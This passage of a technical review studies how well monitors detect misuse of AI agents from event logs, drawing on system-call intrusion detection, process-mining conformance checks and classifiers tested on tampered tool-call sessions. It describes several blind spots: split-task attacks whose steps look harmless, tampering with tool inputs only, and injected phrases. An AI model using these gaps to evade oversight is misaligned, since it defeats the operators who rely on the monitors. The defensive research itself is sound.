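|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, mmap | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | read, mmap, mmap | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | mmap, mmap, open | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | mmap, open, mmap | No | 1 |
| 5 | open, mmap, mmap | No | 1 |

Two of the five windows are missing from the database, a mismatch rate of 40%. This rate depends on the length of the run, because a short attack inside a long stretch of ordinary work changes it very little. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore preferred a score based on the strangest single window:

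score = (1/k) × max over windows w of [min over normal sequences n of d(w, n)].

Here k is the window's width and d(w, n) is the number of positions in which w and n differ. The score in this example is 1/3. It would be 1 if some window differed from every normal sequence in all positions.

### What the detector caught

The researchers tested three programs, sendmail (email), lpr (printing) and ftpd (file transfer). For sendmail they wrote 112 test messages that varied in length, content, destination and other respects. Handling these messages took more than 1.5 million system calls, but the database held only 1,318 different sequences of ten calls. The program used 53 different calls, which could form more than 10¹⁷ sequences of that length. The databases for lpr and ftpd held 198 and 1,017 sequences.

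Other programs looked very different from sendmail. When Hofmeyr and colleagues compared nine runs of ordinary programs with its database, between 57% and 99% of the windows were unknown. They then tried real intrusions, failed attempts and a fault in which two mail accounts forwarded messages to each other endlessly:

| Event | Program | Unknown windows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow through the system's message log | sendmail | 17–30% | 0.7 |
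| Mail appended to a protected file | sendmail | 25% | 0.6 |
| Misuse of an old mail alias | sendmail | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| File overwritten through the print queue | lpr | 9% | 0.5 |
| Misconfigured file server | ftpd | 38% | 0.7 |
| First failed break-in | sendmail | 22% | 0.6 |
| Second failed break-in | sendmail | 33% | 0.6 |
| Forwarding loop | sendmail | 10–18% | 0.4–0.6 |

All eight events produced unknown sequences. The weakest signal came from the mail alias, which in some runs produced only seven unknown windows. In one overflow attack the anomalies began at the start, so the researchers thought a real-time monitor might sometimes raise the alarm before the intruder gained access.

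These tests could not produce false alarms, because the researchers had built the database to include every normal variation they tried. They also chose the programs and the intrusions, and eight events are too few to estimate recall for attacks in general.

### False alarms on real printers

To measure false alarms, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded 2,766 print jobs from everyday use of lpr on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over two weeks. They built databases from 700 randomly chosen jobs, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. They set the threshold at the level needed to catch the one lpr intrusion they had.

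The false alarm rate was about one per 100 print jobs, or two a day. Doubling the training data to 1,400 jobs halved the rate. In a separate test, the researchers trained on the first 700 jobs in date order, as a working monitor would, and got only six false alarms from the remaining 2,066 jobs. Three of those came from a computer that was missing a file needed for printing. They argued that these three weren't truly false, because an administrator would want to know about such a fault.

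Only 29% of the call sequences recorded from lpr at MIT also appeared in recordings from one computer in New Mexico, in a comparison that used a window shorter than ten calls. Both sites' databases still detected the intrusion. But a database from one site would probably raise many false alarms at the other, so each site needs its own.

Building a database from live activity is also risky, because any attack during the recording becomes part of "normal". Hofmeyr and colleagues could rule out the one lpr intrusion they knew of because it required far more print jobs than the site ever produced in a day. A decomposition attack would be much harder to exclude from an agent's training data, since each step looks harmless even to someone who reads the content.

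Hofmeyr and colleagues were more willing to accept missed attacks than false alarms, because other defences may catch what one detector misses. If three independent detectors each miss half of all attacks, only one attack in eight escapes all three, but their false alarms add up. A category-only monitor could be a useful layer despite low recall. However, the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and two monitors that read the same event log would often miss the same attacks.

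### Why later detectors read the arguments

The method relies on two assumptions that Forrest and colleagues stated in 1996: a program's calls follow consistent short patterns in normal use, and an attack makes the program produce unusual ones. They expected the method to miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because the programs then behave normally. They also expected it to miss attacks during which the privileged program makes only its usual calls.

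In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) review the large body of work that followed their original research. They describe the order of calls as a record of the path a program takes through its code. The arguments show what data the program handles. A program that opens its own settings and one that opens a list of passwords can make the same calls in the same order and differ only in the file name. Attackers who knew how these detectors worked could also keep their actions within normal-looking sequences.

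Several groups therefore put the arguments back:

- Tandon and Chan combined rules about sequences with rules about arguments. Their system detected attacks better but ran four to ten times more slowly.
- Kruegel and colleagues ignored the order of calls and modelled only the arguments, for example the length of a text and the characters in it. This worked against attacks, mainly ones that overflow a program's memory, and added little processing.
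- Bhatkar and colleagues found that detection improved further when they modelled how data moves between calls as well as the path through the code.
- A commercial product, Primary Response, profiled the arguments of calls that involve files, partly to reduce false alarms.

Some groups added metadata instead. Sekar and colleagues recorded where in the program's code each call was made. Their detector caught more attacks, raised fewer false alarms, and learned normal behaviour about ten times faster than one that used short sequences. More metadata could also help a category-only monitor of agents, although the log could not record code locations because an agent has no fixed code.

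Better statistical methods seem to have helped less. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, by Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, compared several ways to model the sequences, from a plain list of those seen before to statistical models. Forrest and colleagues later wrote that, in this comparison, the choice of data set affected performance significantly more than the choice of model. For agents, this suggests that what the log records and how regular the work is may matter more than the algorithm used to analyze the log.

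### Axelsson's argument about rare attacks

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how many alarms would be false in a hypothetical office with a few dozen computers. Each day the office logs 1,000,000 records and suffers two intrusions, affecting ten records apiece. A random record therefore has a 20 in 1,000,000 chance of belonging to an intrusion.

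The precision formula given earlier is a form of Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alarm given an attack into the chance of an attack given an alarm. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it gives

precision = (0.00002 × 1) ÷ (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 2/3.

Axelsson calculated the share of true alarms for several detectors:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are true |
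|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

In the first row, the detector flags every hostile record and only one in 100,000 harmless ones, but a third of its alarms are still false. Reducing the recall to 70% changes that share little. A false-positive rate 100 times higher makes the alarms almost worthless, because harmless records outnumber hostile ones by about 50,000 to one. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what a detector can achieve more than missed attacks do.

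He assumed that security staff could tolerate about half of their alarms being false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also assumed the intrusion rate. Someone using a stolen account might affect far more than ten records, which would make such attacks less rare in the log.

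Axelsson compared published test results with his target of 70% recall and one false alarm per 100,000 events. Detectors based on statistics of past behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some of the detectors that Warrender and colleagues tested on system calls came close to the target, but Axelsson hesitated to generalize from these results because they depended on one way of selecting data.

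These figures depend on what counts as an "event". Suppose a monitor judges each of an agent's actions separately, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. If its errors are independent, about 5% of harmless 50-action sessions will contain at least one false alarm. A low false-positive rate per action can therefore still mean an unusably high rate per session. The same calculation for agent traffic needs a base rate in the same unit as the false-positive rate.

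Counting alarms per day avoids some of this confusion. The detector on the MIT printers raised two false alarms a day. Axelsson's office has two intrusions a day, so if the same detector caught both, half its alarms there would be false. With one intrusion a year, it would raise 730 false alarms for every true one.

One way to limit the harm from false alarms is to make the response mild. Forrest and colleagues describe pH, an extension of the Linux operating system that slowed suspicious programs instead of stopping them. A single unusual call caused a delay too short to notice, while a cluster caused exponentially longer delays. Real attacks tended to trigger delays of hours or days, which gave an administrator time to step in.

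### From test results to working networks

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used detectors based on machine learning, despite years of good research results. One reason they gave was that errors do a lot of harm, since a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. They also noted that good training data was scarce, that ordinary traffic varied so much that unusual activity was common, and that sound tests were hard to design.

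Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's report that something is unusual and the operator's need to know whether it is harmful. The gap is wider for a monitor that sees only the categories of an agent's actions, especially if nobody stored the content a reviewer would need to check an alarm.

Much of this criticism still applies. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) reviews detectors that read flow records, which summarize each network connection without its contents. Encryption, privacy rules and traffic volume have made these records more important, and similar concerns favour agent logs without content. The review cites systems with nearly 100% accuracy on standard test data, but finds that many reported gains disappear when researchers test on traffic from after the training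 period and keep information about the test data out of training.

Detectors also transfer poorly from one network to another. El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that models trained on one popular data set often do badly on another, and that the data sets contain wrong labels and unrealistic gaps between attacks and normal traffic. They also report that the base-rate problem persists in modern detectors.

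They are more positive about detectors that examine many connections together. Evidence of a multi-stage attack may be spread over several machines and days, so a detector that judges each connection separately cannot detect the pattern. More context helps if the attack leaves a measurable pattern in time or in who communicates with whom. Likewise, examining more of an agent's log helps reveal a split task only if the steps form an unusual pattern of categories.

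Good test results may not carry over to practical use. In *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026), a learned classifier did well on its benchmark but raised almost no alarms on live laboratory traffic. Suricata, a program that looks for signatures of known attacks, made most of the useful detections.

*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) includes a simple detector with 97.6% precision and a false-positive rate of 0.9% on one data set. By Bayes' rule, this precision requires attacks to make up at least 27% of the test samples. At Axelsson's base rate, even with perfect recall, about one alarm in 450 would correspond to a real attack.

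### How far programs resemble agents

Work on system calls shows that the names and order of actions can be enough to detect an attack without any content. The result depends heavily on privileged programs being repetitive. A program's code is fixed, so each path through it produces the same calls in the same order. An agent decides its next step from the conversation so far, so two harmless requests to fix a bug may lead to quite different sequences of searches, edits and commands.

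In this respect agents are closer to human users than to mail servers. Forrest and colleagues recall that earlier detectors based on user behaviour drew criticism for many false alarms, because people behave erratically. A coding agent may be more regular than a person in some ways, such as usually running tests after an edit, but that would not make its whole session predictable.

Agent logs are also shorter and may have far fewer categories. In the sendmail tests, one message took more than 13,000 system calls on average, while an agent may finish a task in a few dozen actions. With ten categories and a window of three actions, only 1,000 sequences are possible, and ordinary work might produce most of them. Hofmeyr and colleagues point out that if normal behaviour includes every possible sequence, this kind of detector can never find an anomaly. With a longer window, more harmless sequences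 would be new to the detector, and each could cause a false alarm. The sendmail database avoided both problems because it was small and soon stopped growing.

The attacks also differ. Most of the intrusions on sendmail, lpr and ftpd made a program behave in unusual ways, which left unknown sequences in the record. In a decomposition attack, the agent may search, read, write and send messages exactly as it does for other users. This is closer to an intruder using a stolen password, whom the researchers expected to miss. Sequence detection has a better chance of catching a hijacked agent that abruptly abandons its task, because that agent behaves more like the compromised mail server.

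How well the method works for agents also depends on the agent's job. An agent that handles invoices in the same few steps every day has a much narrower range of normal behaviour than a general coding agent, so a split task that needed other steps would stand out more. Models of business processes rely on the same regularity, but they start from the procedure the work should follow.

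## Checking event logs against a model of normal work

Process mining uses event logs to work out how an organization actually handles orders, invoices and similar work. One branch of it, conformance checking, compares each piece of work with a model of the intended procedure. Many of these methods need only the name and time of each step, so a category-only monitor could use them. The published tests cover mistakes, failures induced by researchers, and agents that someone misdirected, but not split tasks.

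### Cases, activities and graphs

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) explains the basic terms. A case is one run of a process, such as the handling of one invoice. An activity is a unit of work within it, such as "approve". In process mining, each entry in an event log records an activity and the case it belongs to. A trace is the ordered series of events in one case, and traces with the same order of activities belong to the same variant. For an AI agent, a case could be a session, and an activity could be a tool name or a category.

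Suppose a log covers 100 invoices. In 94 cases, someone created the invoice, approved it and paid it. In the other six, nobody approved it before payment. A program can draw this log as a directly-follows graph, with an arrow from each activity to whichever came next and a count on each arrow:

| Arrow | Cases |
|---|---|
| create → approve | 94 |
| approve → pay | 94 |
| create → pay | 6 |

The last arrow shows six invoices paid without approval. It doesn't show whether that was wrong, since small invoices might not need approval. Conformance checking therefore needs a process model, which defines the permitted sequences. A manager can write the model, or a program can derive it from past cases. Like the databases of normal system calls, a derived model may treat any misconduct in the old log as permitted.

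### A missing approval and a wrong amount

Some conformance checks test individual rules, for example that a payment must follow an approval. An alignment instead compares the whole trace with the closest sequence that the model permits. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls alignments the state of the art and notes that leading vendors have built conformance checking into their process mining tools.

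Suppose the model permits only create, approve, pay, and the log of one case contains create, pay. The best alignment matches two steps and leaves a gap for the third:

| Model | Log | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| create | create | 0 |
| approve | (missing) | 1 |
| pay | pay | 0 |

These are the standard costs in *Mining Uncertain Event Data in Process Mining* (2019): zero for a matching step, and one for each step that appears only in the log or only in the model. Rehse and colleagues describe how to turn the cost into a score called fitness:

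fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost of the worst alignment).

*Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) defines the worst alignment as the one with the highest cost. Here, that alignment matches no steps. In it, both logged steps count as extra and all three model steps count as missing, so its cost is 5. The fitness of this case is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

In a long procedure, a serious fault can lower the score only slightly. If the model has 20 steps and the log lacks only the approval, the fitness is 1 − 1/39, or about 0.97. An analyst can correct for this by giving steps different penalties. If a missing approval has a penalty of 3, the fitness of the short example falls to 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. The alignment is often more useful to a reviewer than the score, because it shows which step is missing.

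Suppose an employee creates, approves and pays an invoice in the right order, but pays €50,000 instead of €5,000. Every step matches the model, so the alignment cost is 0 and the fitness is 1. The salary theft described earlier would also have a fitness of 1 under a model of the invoice task.

Data-aware checking is designed for such cases. *CoCoMoT* (2021) aligns traces with process models that cover data as well as the order of steps. Such a model can require the amount paid to equal the amount approved, but only if the log contains both amounts. Other data rules need only metadata. For example, a monitor can check that nobody approves their own invoice if the log records who performed each step. An operator could write similar rules about when an agent acts, how large the results are or which account it uses.

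Broad categories weaken even the check on order. If the log records both "create" and "approve" as "record changed", the model becomes "record changed", "record changed", "payment made". An invoice that someone created, edited and paid without approval would fit this model.

### Errors of order and errors of detail

Anomaly detectors learn what is normal from the log itself, so they don't need a written procedure. *BINet* (Nolle, Luettgen and colleagues, 2019) trains a neural network to predict the next activity in a case and its attributes, such as the employee who carried it out. The network flags activities and attribute values to which it assigns a low probability. It doesn't read documents or messages.

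Nolle and colleagues tested BINet on 29 artificial logs and 15 real ones, after planting errors in 30% of the cases. The table shows how many of the planted errors the simplest version of BINet flagged in the artificial logs, calculated from their counts:

| Planted error | What changed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Up to three unfamiliar activities added | 98% |
| Skip | Up to three necessary steps left out | 90% |
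| Attribute | Wrong attribute value in up to three events | 84% |
| Early | Up to two steps moved forward | 65% |
| Rework | Up to three steps repeated | 45% |
| Late | Up to two steps moved back | 40% |

BINet did best on inserted steps, but this result is the least relevant to a category-only monitor. Inserted steps were easy to recognize because their names never occurred in the normal process. In a log with ten categories, an unfamiliar action usually gets a familiar label, so an inserted step would look more like a repeated or misplaced one, and BINet missed about half of those.

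BINet detected wrong attributes more reliably than most errors in the order of steps, but it also wrongly flagged about 8% of ordinary attribute values, compared with 0.3% of ordinary activities. More detail in the log thus helped it find errors that the order of steps could not reveal, but also led to more false alarms.

BINet also missed 43% of the gaps left by moved steps. Nolle and colleagues explain that no method could have found some of these, because the random process models often allowed a step to be skipped, and a case without an optional step is normal. The more freedom a process allows, the more deviations are undetectable for this reason.

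They compared detectors by F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1. When the task was only to identify the altered cases, the same version of BINet scored between 0.74 and 0.78 on the groups of artificial logs and between 0.37 and 0.62 on the real ones. The real logs probably contained genuine anomalies that nobody had labelled, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct. On the other hand, the high share of planted errors inflates precision.

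An adapted version of a sliding-window detector from the system-call research scored only 0.40 to 0.53 on the artificial logs. On one real log, however, it scored 0.68 and beat every version of BINet. That log was the only one without attributes, so the detectors had little to use except the order of activities. The result comes from a single log, but it fits the earlier finding that the choice of data can matter more than the choice of model.

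Another method in the comparison built its model of normal work from the same log it then checked. It accepted every case as normal and scored 0.

### How much an agent varies between runs

All these checks rely on harmless runs of the same task looking alike. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested whether they do, using six models and 19 office tasks, such as finding a free hour in a calendar. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. Two runs had a similarity of 1 if the agent called the same tools in the same order, and a lower similarity the more calls had to be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other.

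The average similarity was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. This is encouraging for a category-only monitor, because it keeps the more stable part of the record. Tool order was less similar for vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", than for clear ones (0.79 versus 0.89). But even the hard tasks were short, averaging only three tool calls.

In Yagubyan's data, agents completed 90% of runs correctly where the order of tools was consistent and 61% where it was not. Alarms about unusual sequences may therefore mostly point to agents struggling with harmless work. Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between runs began within the first two calls, and suggests checking only those calls against a reference run. This check would take little computation, but the harmful step in the salary theft comes last.

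Agents' actions vary more on longer tasks. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 research questions and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question, depending on the model. In a separate test on 50 coding tasks, GPT-5 took 10.5 steps on average and Gemini 3 Pro took 81.8. The standard deviation of the step count ranged from 18% to 69% of the mean, depending on the model. An operator who switches models may therefore have to rebuild the profile of normal work, even if the agent's job stays the same.

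Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, treated 290 runs of one system as an event log, from which they mined only the agent, tool and time of each call. In each run, a manager and two other agents had to calculate 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. The runs took different paths even on this simple task. In most of them, the manager called the calculation tools itself, although its role was to delegate. Sometimes another agent called the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula had none.

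The researchers could detect both problems from the log of names and times, but not explain them. They had to check the fuller logs to find that the model had added its own parentheses. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) builds on this approach. It also mines repeated runs, but it uses the input and output text of each action.

Fournier and colleagues also calculated how many runs an analyst must collect to see rare paths. If a harmless path occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a path that occurs in 1% of runs, this chance falls below 5% only after 298 runs. An operator with fewer runs may well miss the path, and the monitor would then raise a false alarm when the path occurs. The operator would need that many runs for each kind of task, and again whenever the agent's behaviour changes.

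### Rules about the order of tool calls

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the software company SAP, applied standard process mining tools to agents. The team built a simulated coffee shop in which four agents took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled complaints. In a workshop, 18 practitioners used the system and produced 371 cases, including failures that the team had induced. The directly-follows graph showed, for example, that the order agent handed work to the inventory agent 191 times and to the customer service agent 66 times.

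Conformance checking revealed skipped steps. The order agent sometimes didn't calculate the total, and the barista agent skipped estimating the preparation time and later remade an item. In a group of 17 similar orders, the barista agent made the estimate for 13 and skipped it for four, but all 17 went through. The four omissions are violations only if the shop's rules require the estimate.

The log held prompts, tool arguments, replies and any reasoning the model supplied. A monitor could have found the skipped steps from tool names alone, but not from broad categories if the estimate and the total both appeared as "command run". Vu and colleagues also warn that an adversarial request could lead the customer service agent to grant an undeserved refund, and that nobody could detect this without the agent's reasoning. The sequence of steps might be the same as for a legitimate refund.

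Their study shows that these tools work on agent logs, but it gives no recall or false-positive rate. The practitioners judged how useful the results seemed, and 78% named the view of process variants as the most valuable.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, turned procedures into exact rules. They used a form of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen before or after something else. One of their examples is

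G(search → F cite),

which means that every search must eventually lead to a citation. G stands for "always" and F for "eventually". Their compliance score is 1 minus the weight of the broken rules divided by the weight of all rules. It needs no language model as a judge, so the same log always gets the same score.

Only some rules let a monitor act in time. If a rule requires an approval before a payment, the monitor can stop any payment that has no approval before it. But if a rule requires every search to eventually lead to a citation, the monitor can't identify a violation until the session ends, because the agent could still comply. A monitor meant to prevent harm therefore needs rules about what must come before a dangerous step.

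Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure with artificial arithmetic tools. The rules covered the order, number and arguments of tool calls, so computing the full score requires seeing the content of the calls. The models passed 86% to 98% of the checks on the number of calls but only 11% to 69% of the checks on overall order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 15% of the order checks but gave the correct answer in 94% of runs.

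This is a serious problem for a monitor that treats a broken order rule as a sign of misuse. The models in these tests broke the rules even though nobody was trying to do harm, partly by making calls in parallel that the procedure required one after another. An operator would have to drop the rules that agents often break in ordinary work, or train the agent to follow them. When Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model on the compliance score, its average compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78.

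### Profiles that include inputs and outputs

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built TraceAegis, a monitor that checks both the order and the content of tool calls. They recorded the calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools, so the monitor had every tool's inputs and outputs but not the agent's instructions or reasoning. TraceAegis learns from normal runs which tools follow which, and a language model writes down the conditions under which each sequence makes sense. For a new run, TraceAegis checks the order first. If the order is familiar, a language model checks whether the inputs and outputs fit the conditions.

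Liu and colleagues built two test sets, one with an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and one with an agent that handles purchase requests. Each contained 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, for example because the user asked the agent to search for sensitive files. The other half had a familiar sequence but the wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the results were:

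| Agent | Unfamiliar order flagged | Familiar order, wrong content flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 | 0.965 |
| Purchasing | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 0.932 |

A monitor that checked only whether it had seen the order of calls before would have missed the entire second group, so its recall could not exceed 50%. Its recall would probably be even lower if it saw categories instead of tool names. Order still helped the monitor that read content. When Liu and colleagues removed the part that reconstructs the structure of the calls, that monitor's F1 score for the hospital agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756.

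The published precision and accuracy imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs for the hospital agent and 21 in 300 for the purchasing agent. If 2% of real runs were abnormal, about 37% of the hospital agent's alarms and 21% of the purchasing agent's would be correct. These rates are much better than the rates for the content-blind detector described earlier, but the two agents follow far more regular procedures than a general assistant does.

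Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. The company's testers created 140 abnormal sequences, and TraceAegis flagged 132. In one example, the agent wrote its report before it had checked the running code, which a monitor could see from the tool names. In another, a script appeared in place of an ordinary web address, which a monitor could detect only from the content. Liu and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate for this test.

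### When the process is stable enough

A written procedure makes alarms easier to understand. A reviewer can see from a broken rule that the agent made a payment without an approval, whereas an anomaly score shows only that the session was unusual. This narrows the gap that Sommer and Paxson described between an unusual event and a harmful one. The checks are also repeatable, so an operator can run a new rule on last month's log and count the false alarms before relying on it. If the rules concern only the order of steps, the log needs little private data.

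These advantages depend on knowing what normal work looks like. Rehse and colleagues report that conformance checking is still not widespread in practice, partly because process models are often unavailable. A useful model for a general coding agent is hard to imagine. One that permits searches, edits and commands in any order gives every session made up of those actions a fitness of 1, while one that allows only a single order will flag a large share of legitimate sessions. The monitor also has to identify which procedure applies. Vu and colleagues assume that each conversation concerns a single request, so a user who changes the subject halfway through could produce a trace that fits no procedure.

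Even a strict model will miss a decomposition attack whose steps fit the permitted sequence. Elkoussy and Perez point out that a high compliance score does not make a harmful procedure safe. Order rules are more likely to catch an attack that has to skip a required check or repeat a step too often. For example, an invoice agent that normally sends one message per session would stand out if it sent six.

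A few rules about the riskiest actions, such as requiring approval before any payment, may be enough without a complete model. These rules can also help operators choose sessions for closer review. They don't restrict the rest of the agent's work, so they should cause fewer false alarms than a complete model, but they catch only violations that someone anticipated.

An operator can also make the work more regular. When Fournier and colleagues saw the manager doing calculations, they changed its settings to give it no tools, but it still called some. It stopped only after they also rewrote its instructions to forbid this more strictly. From then on, a single calculation by the manager would have been a clear violation, visible from the names of the agent and the tool.

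## Detecting attacks on agents with and without content

Most agents have no written procedure that a monitor could check their actions against. The alternative is to train a classifier on sessions labelled as harmless or attacked. *MCPShield* (Zavrak, 2026), the current version of the tool-call traffic study mentioned earlier, trained such classifiers on the same sessions with and without content. This is the most direct published comparison of the two kinds of record for AI agents, but it tested tampering by an outsider rather than split tasks.

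### The tampered sessions

The main data come from the security benchmark *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025). It has 80 tasks, such as checking a calendar for events at a certain hour, and lists the tools that each task requires. Eight language models carried out the tasks without interference, which gave Zavrak 605 harmless sessions with at least one tool call. Another 3,797 sessions come from attacks on one model, GLM-4-Flash. The sessions use 34 different tools.

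In these attacks, an outside attacker changes a tool's inputs, its outputs, or both. Suppose a user asks whether the afternoon is free and the attacker changes the calendar tool's output. The agent still makes one call to the same tool, so the category and tool name don't change, but the user gets a wrong answer. About 82% of the attacks changed both inputs and outputs, 11% only outputs and 7% only inputs.

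Fu and colleagues built thousands of attacks from 58 templates. For each of 29 tools, they wrote one fixed set of false inputs and one of false outputs, then combined these in every possible way. A task that needs n tools has 2n places where an attacker can either interfere or not, so it allows up to 2²ⁿ − 1 attacks, which is 3 for a task with one tool and 255 for a task with four.

### Two versions of each session

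Zavrak turned each session into a graph with one node per tool call. Links join consecutive calls and any two calls where text from one's result reappears in the other's arguments. In the metadata version, each node holds the tool's name, the length of the response and a fingerprint of the arguments. The fingerprint is a number that is always the same for identical arguments but carries no information about their meaning.

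In the content version, each node holds 768 numbers, half for the arguments and half for the response. A small language model calculates them from the first 512 characters of each text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

The metadata version contains more information than a list of categories. It distinguishes 34 tools, and the fingerprint could help a classifier recognize recurring false inputs. The links that show text moving between calls also require content, and both versions of the graph seem to include them.

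Zavrak compared several kinds of classifier. Graph neural networks, such as GraphSAGE and GAT, combine the numbers for each call with those of linked calls before classifying the session. Tree ensembles, such as XGBoost and random forest, combine the predictions of many decision trees and ignore the links. For each of three random splits of the tasks, Zavrak trained each classifier on 70%, tested it on 20%, and used the remaining 10% to decide when to stop training.

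### Scores for metadata and content

| Classifier | Record | AUROC (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Metadata | 0.640 ± 0.106 |
| GraphSAGE | Content | 0.917 ± 0.018 |
| Logistic regression | Content | 0.917 ± 0.022 |
| Random forest | Content | 0.974 ± 0.006 |
| XGBoost | Content | 0.975 ± 0.005 |

With metadata, GraphSAGE scored 0.640, only somewhat better than guessing, and its score varied a lot with the choice of test tasks. In another comparison, Zavrak attributes the 0.640 to GAT, which scored 0.891 on content. Content therefore raised the score by between 0.25 and 0.28, whichever network produced the metadata score. The graph's links added little, since logistic regression, which adds up weighted numbers, did as well on content as the best graph network.

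Zavrak concludes that metadata is insufficient whatever the classifier. The tests don't establish this, because the metadata scores come only from graph networks. Zavrak reports no metadata scores for the tree ensembles, which did best on content. A low score also doesn't show how much information a record holds, because another classifier might come closer to the theoretical limit.

Zavrak's explanation is that the attacks mostly changed the text of the calls and not the choice of tools. However, Fu and colleagues found that agents left out at least one required tool in 76% of attacked runs, compared with 25% of runs without an attack. Agents followed the required sequence without fault in 21% of attacked runs and 64% of unattacked runs. A check that flagged every run with a fault in the sequence would therefore have had a recall of 79% and a false-positive rate of 36%. Part of the difference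 between attacked and unattacked runs may come from the models, because only GLM-4-Flash was attacked.

Such a check needs information about which tools the task requires. Without it, a monitor cannot detect that a session is too short. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that omissions in general barely change the shape of a run, while many existing detectors look for failures that change it noticeably.

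### Learning the tasks instead of the attacks

When Zavrak divided the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898 and the score with content rose from 0.891 to 0.992. Zavrak attributes this to each task using its own set of tools, which lets a classifier recognize the task from the tool names.

Recognizing the task probably helped so much because of how Fu and colleagues combined their templates. Each task has at most eight harmless sessions. A task with one tool has up to three attacked sessions, which would make 27% of its sessions attacks, while a task with four tools has up to 255, or 97%. A classifier that recognizes a four-tool task can therefore label every session an attack and nearly always be right without detecting any tampering. Memorizing tasks this way doesn't help with a new one. Even the 0.640 may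 be slightly too high, because sessions with more tools are more often attacks in the test tasks too.

Abbasi and colleagues found no such inflation in AgentDrift, a set of artificial agent sessions in which all tasks in a field, such as banking, share the same tools. A classifier that received only the number of calls to each tool scored 0.777 in their standard test and 0.788 on new tasks. This supports Zavrak's explanation, because the tool names in AgentDrift could not reveal the task. An operator can make the same mistake by testing a monitor on the jobs it was trained on, and the monitor may then fail when employees give the agent new work.

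Even when the training and test sets use different tasks, a test attack can repeat text from the training attacks, because Fu and colleagues used the same false text for a tool in every task. A content classifier may then recognize a few templates without learning to detect tampering in general. Abbasi and colleagues found an extreme case in AgentDojo, another benchmark of attacks on agents. Five fixed phrases occurred in 99.6% of the successfully attacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a plain text search had an AUROC of 0.998. The advantage of content over metadata may be smaller when attackers write new text.

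### Where content falls short

Content helped much less when the attacker had changed only the inputs. In one of Zavrak's three divisions, GraphSAGE detected 87% of the attacks on both inputs and outputs and 82% of those on outputs alone, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those on inputs alone. Zavrak suggests that replacing one value, such as a file path, changes the numbers for a call too little for the attack to stand out from normal variation.

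The salary theft described earlier also differs from the invoice task in a few such details, including the recipient's address. A monitor with access to the decisive fact can therefore still miss it by condensing the text too much before judging it.

All the content classifiers scored lower on a second data set, from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Language models generated its 1,000 sessions from a pool of 2,084 tools, and people checked every session. Software simulated the tool calls and their results, although Zavrak calls the sessions real-world. Li and colleagues also paired safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so the subject of a session is weak evidence of whether it is harmful.

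Zavrak's best classifier here, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.784, with a recall of 61% and a false-positive rate of 21%. Zavrak compared metadata with content only on RAS-Eval, so we don't know how much worse detection from metadata would be on these harder sessions.

Reading the full text did not solve the problem either. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had the best balance of precision and recall. It detected 87% of the unsafe sessions, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Newer, stronger models may do better. In some of the test sessions, an early step introduces a risk that takes effect only several turns later, so these sessions resemble split tasks more than the tampering in RAS-Eval does.

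### From test scores to alarms

XGBoost, the content classifier with the highest AUROC on RAS-Eval, had a recall of 0.927 and a false-positive rate of 0.071. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is attacked, which is an assumption and not a measured rate. Of 100,000 sessions, 100 are then attacked and 99,900 are harmless:

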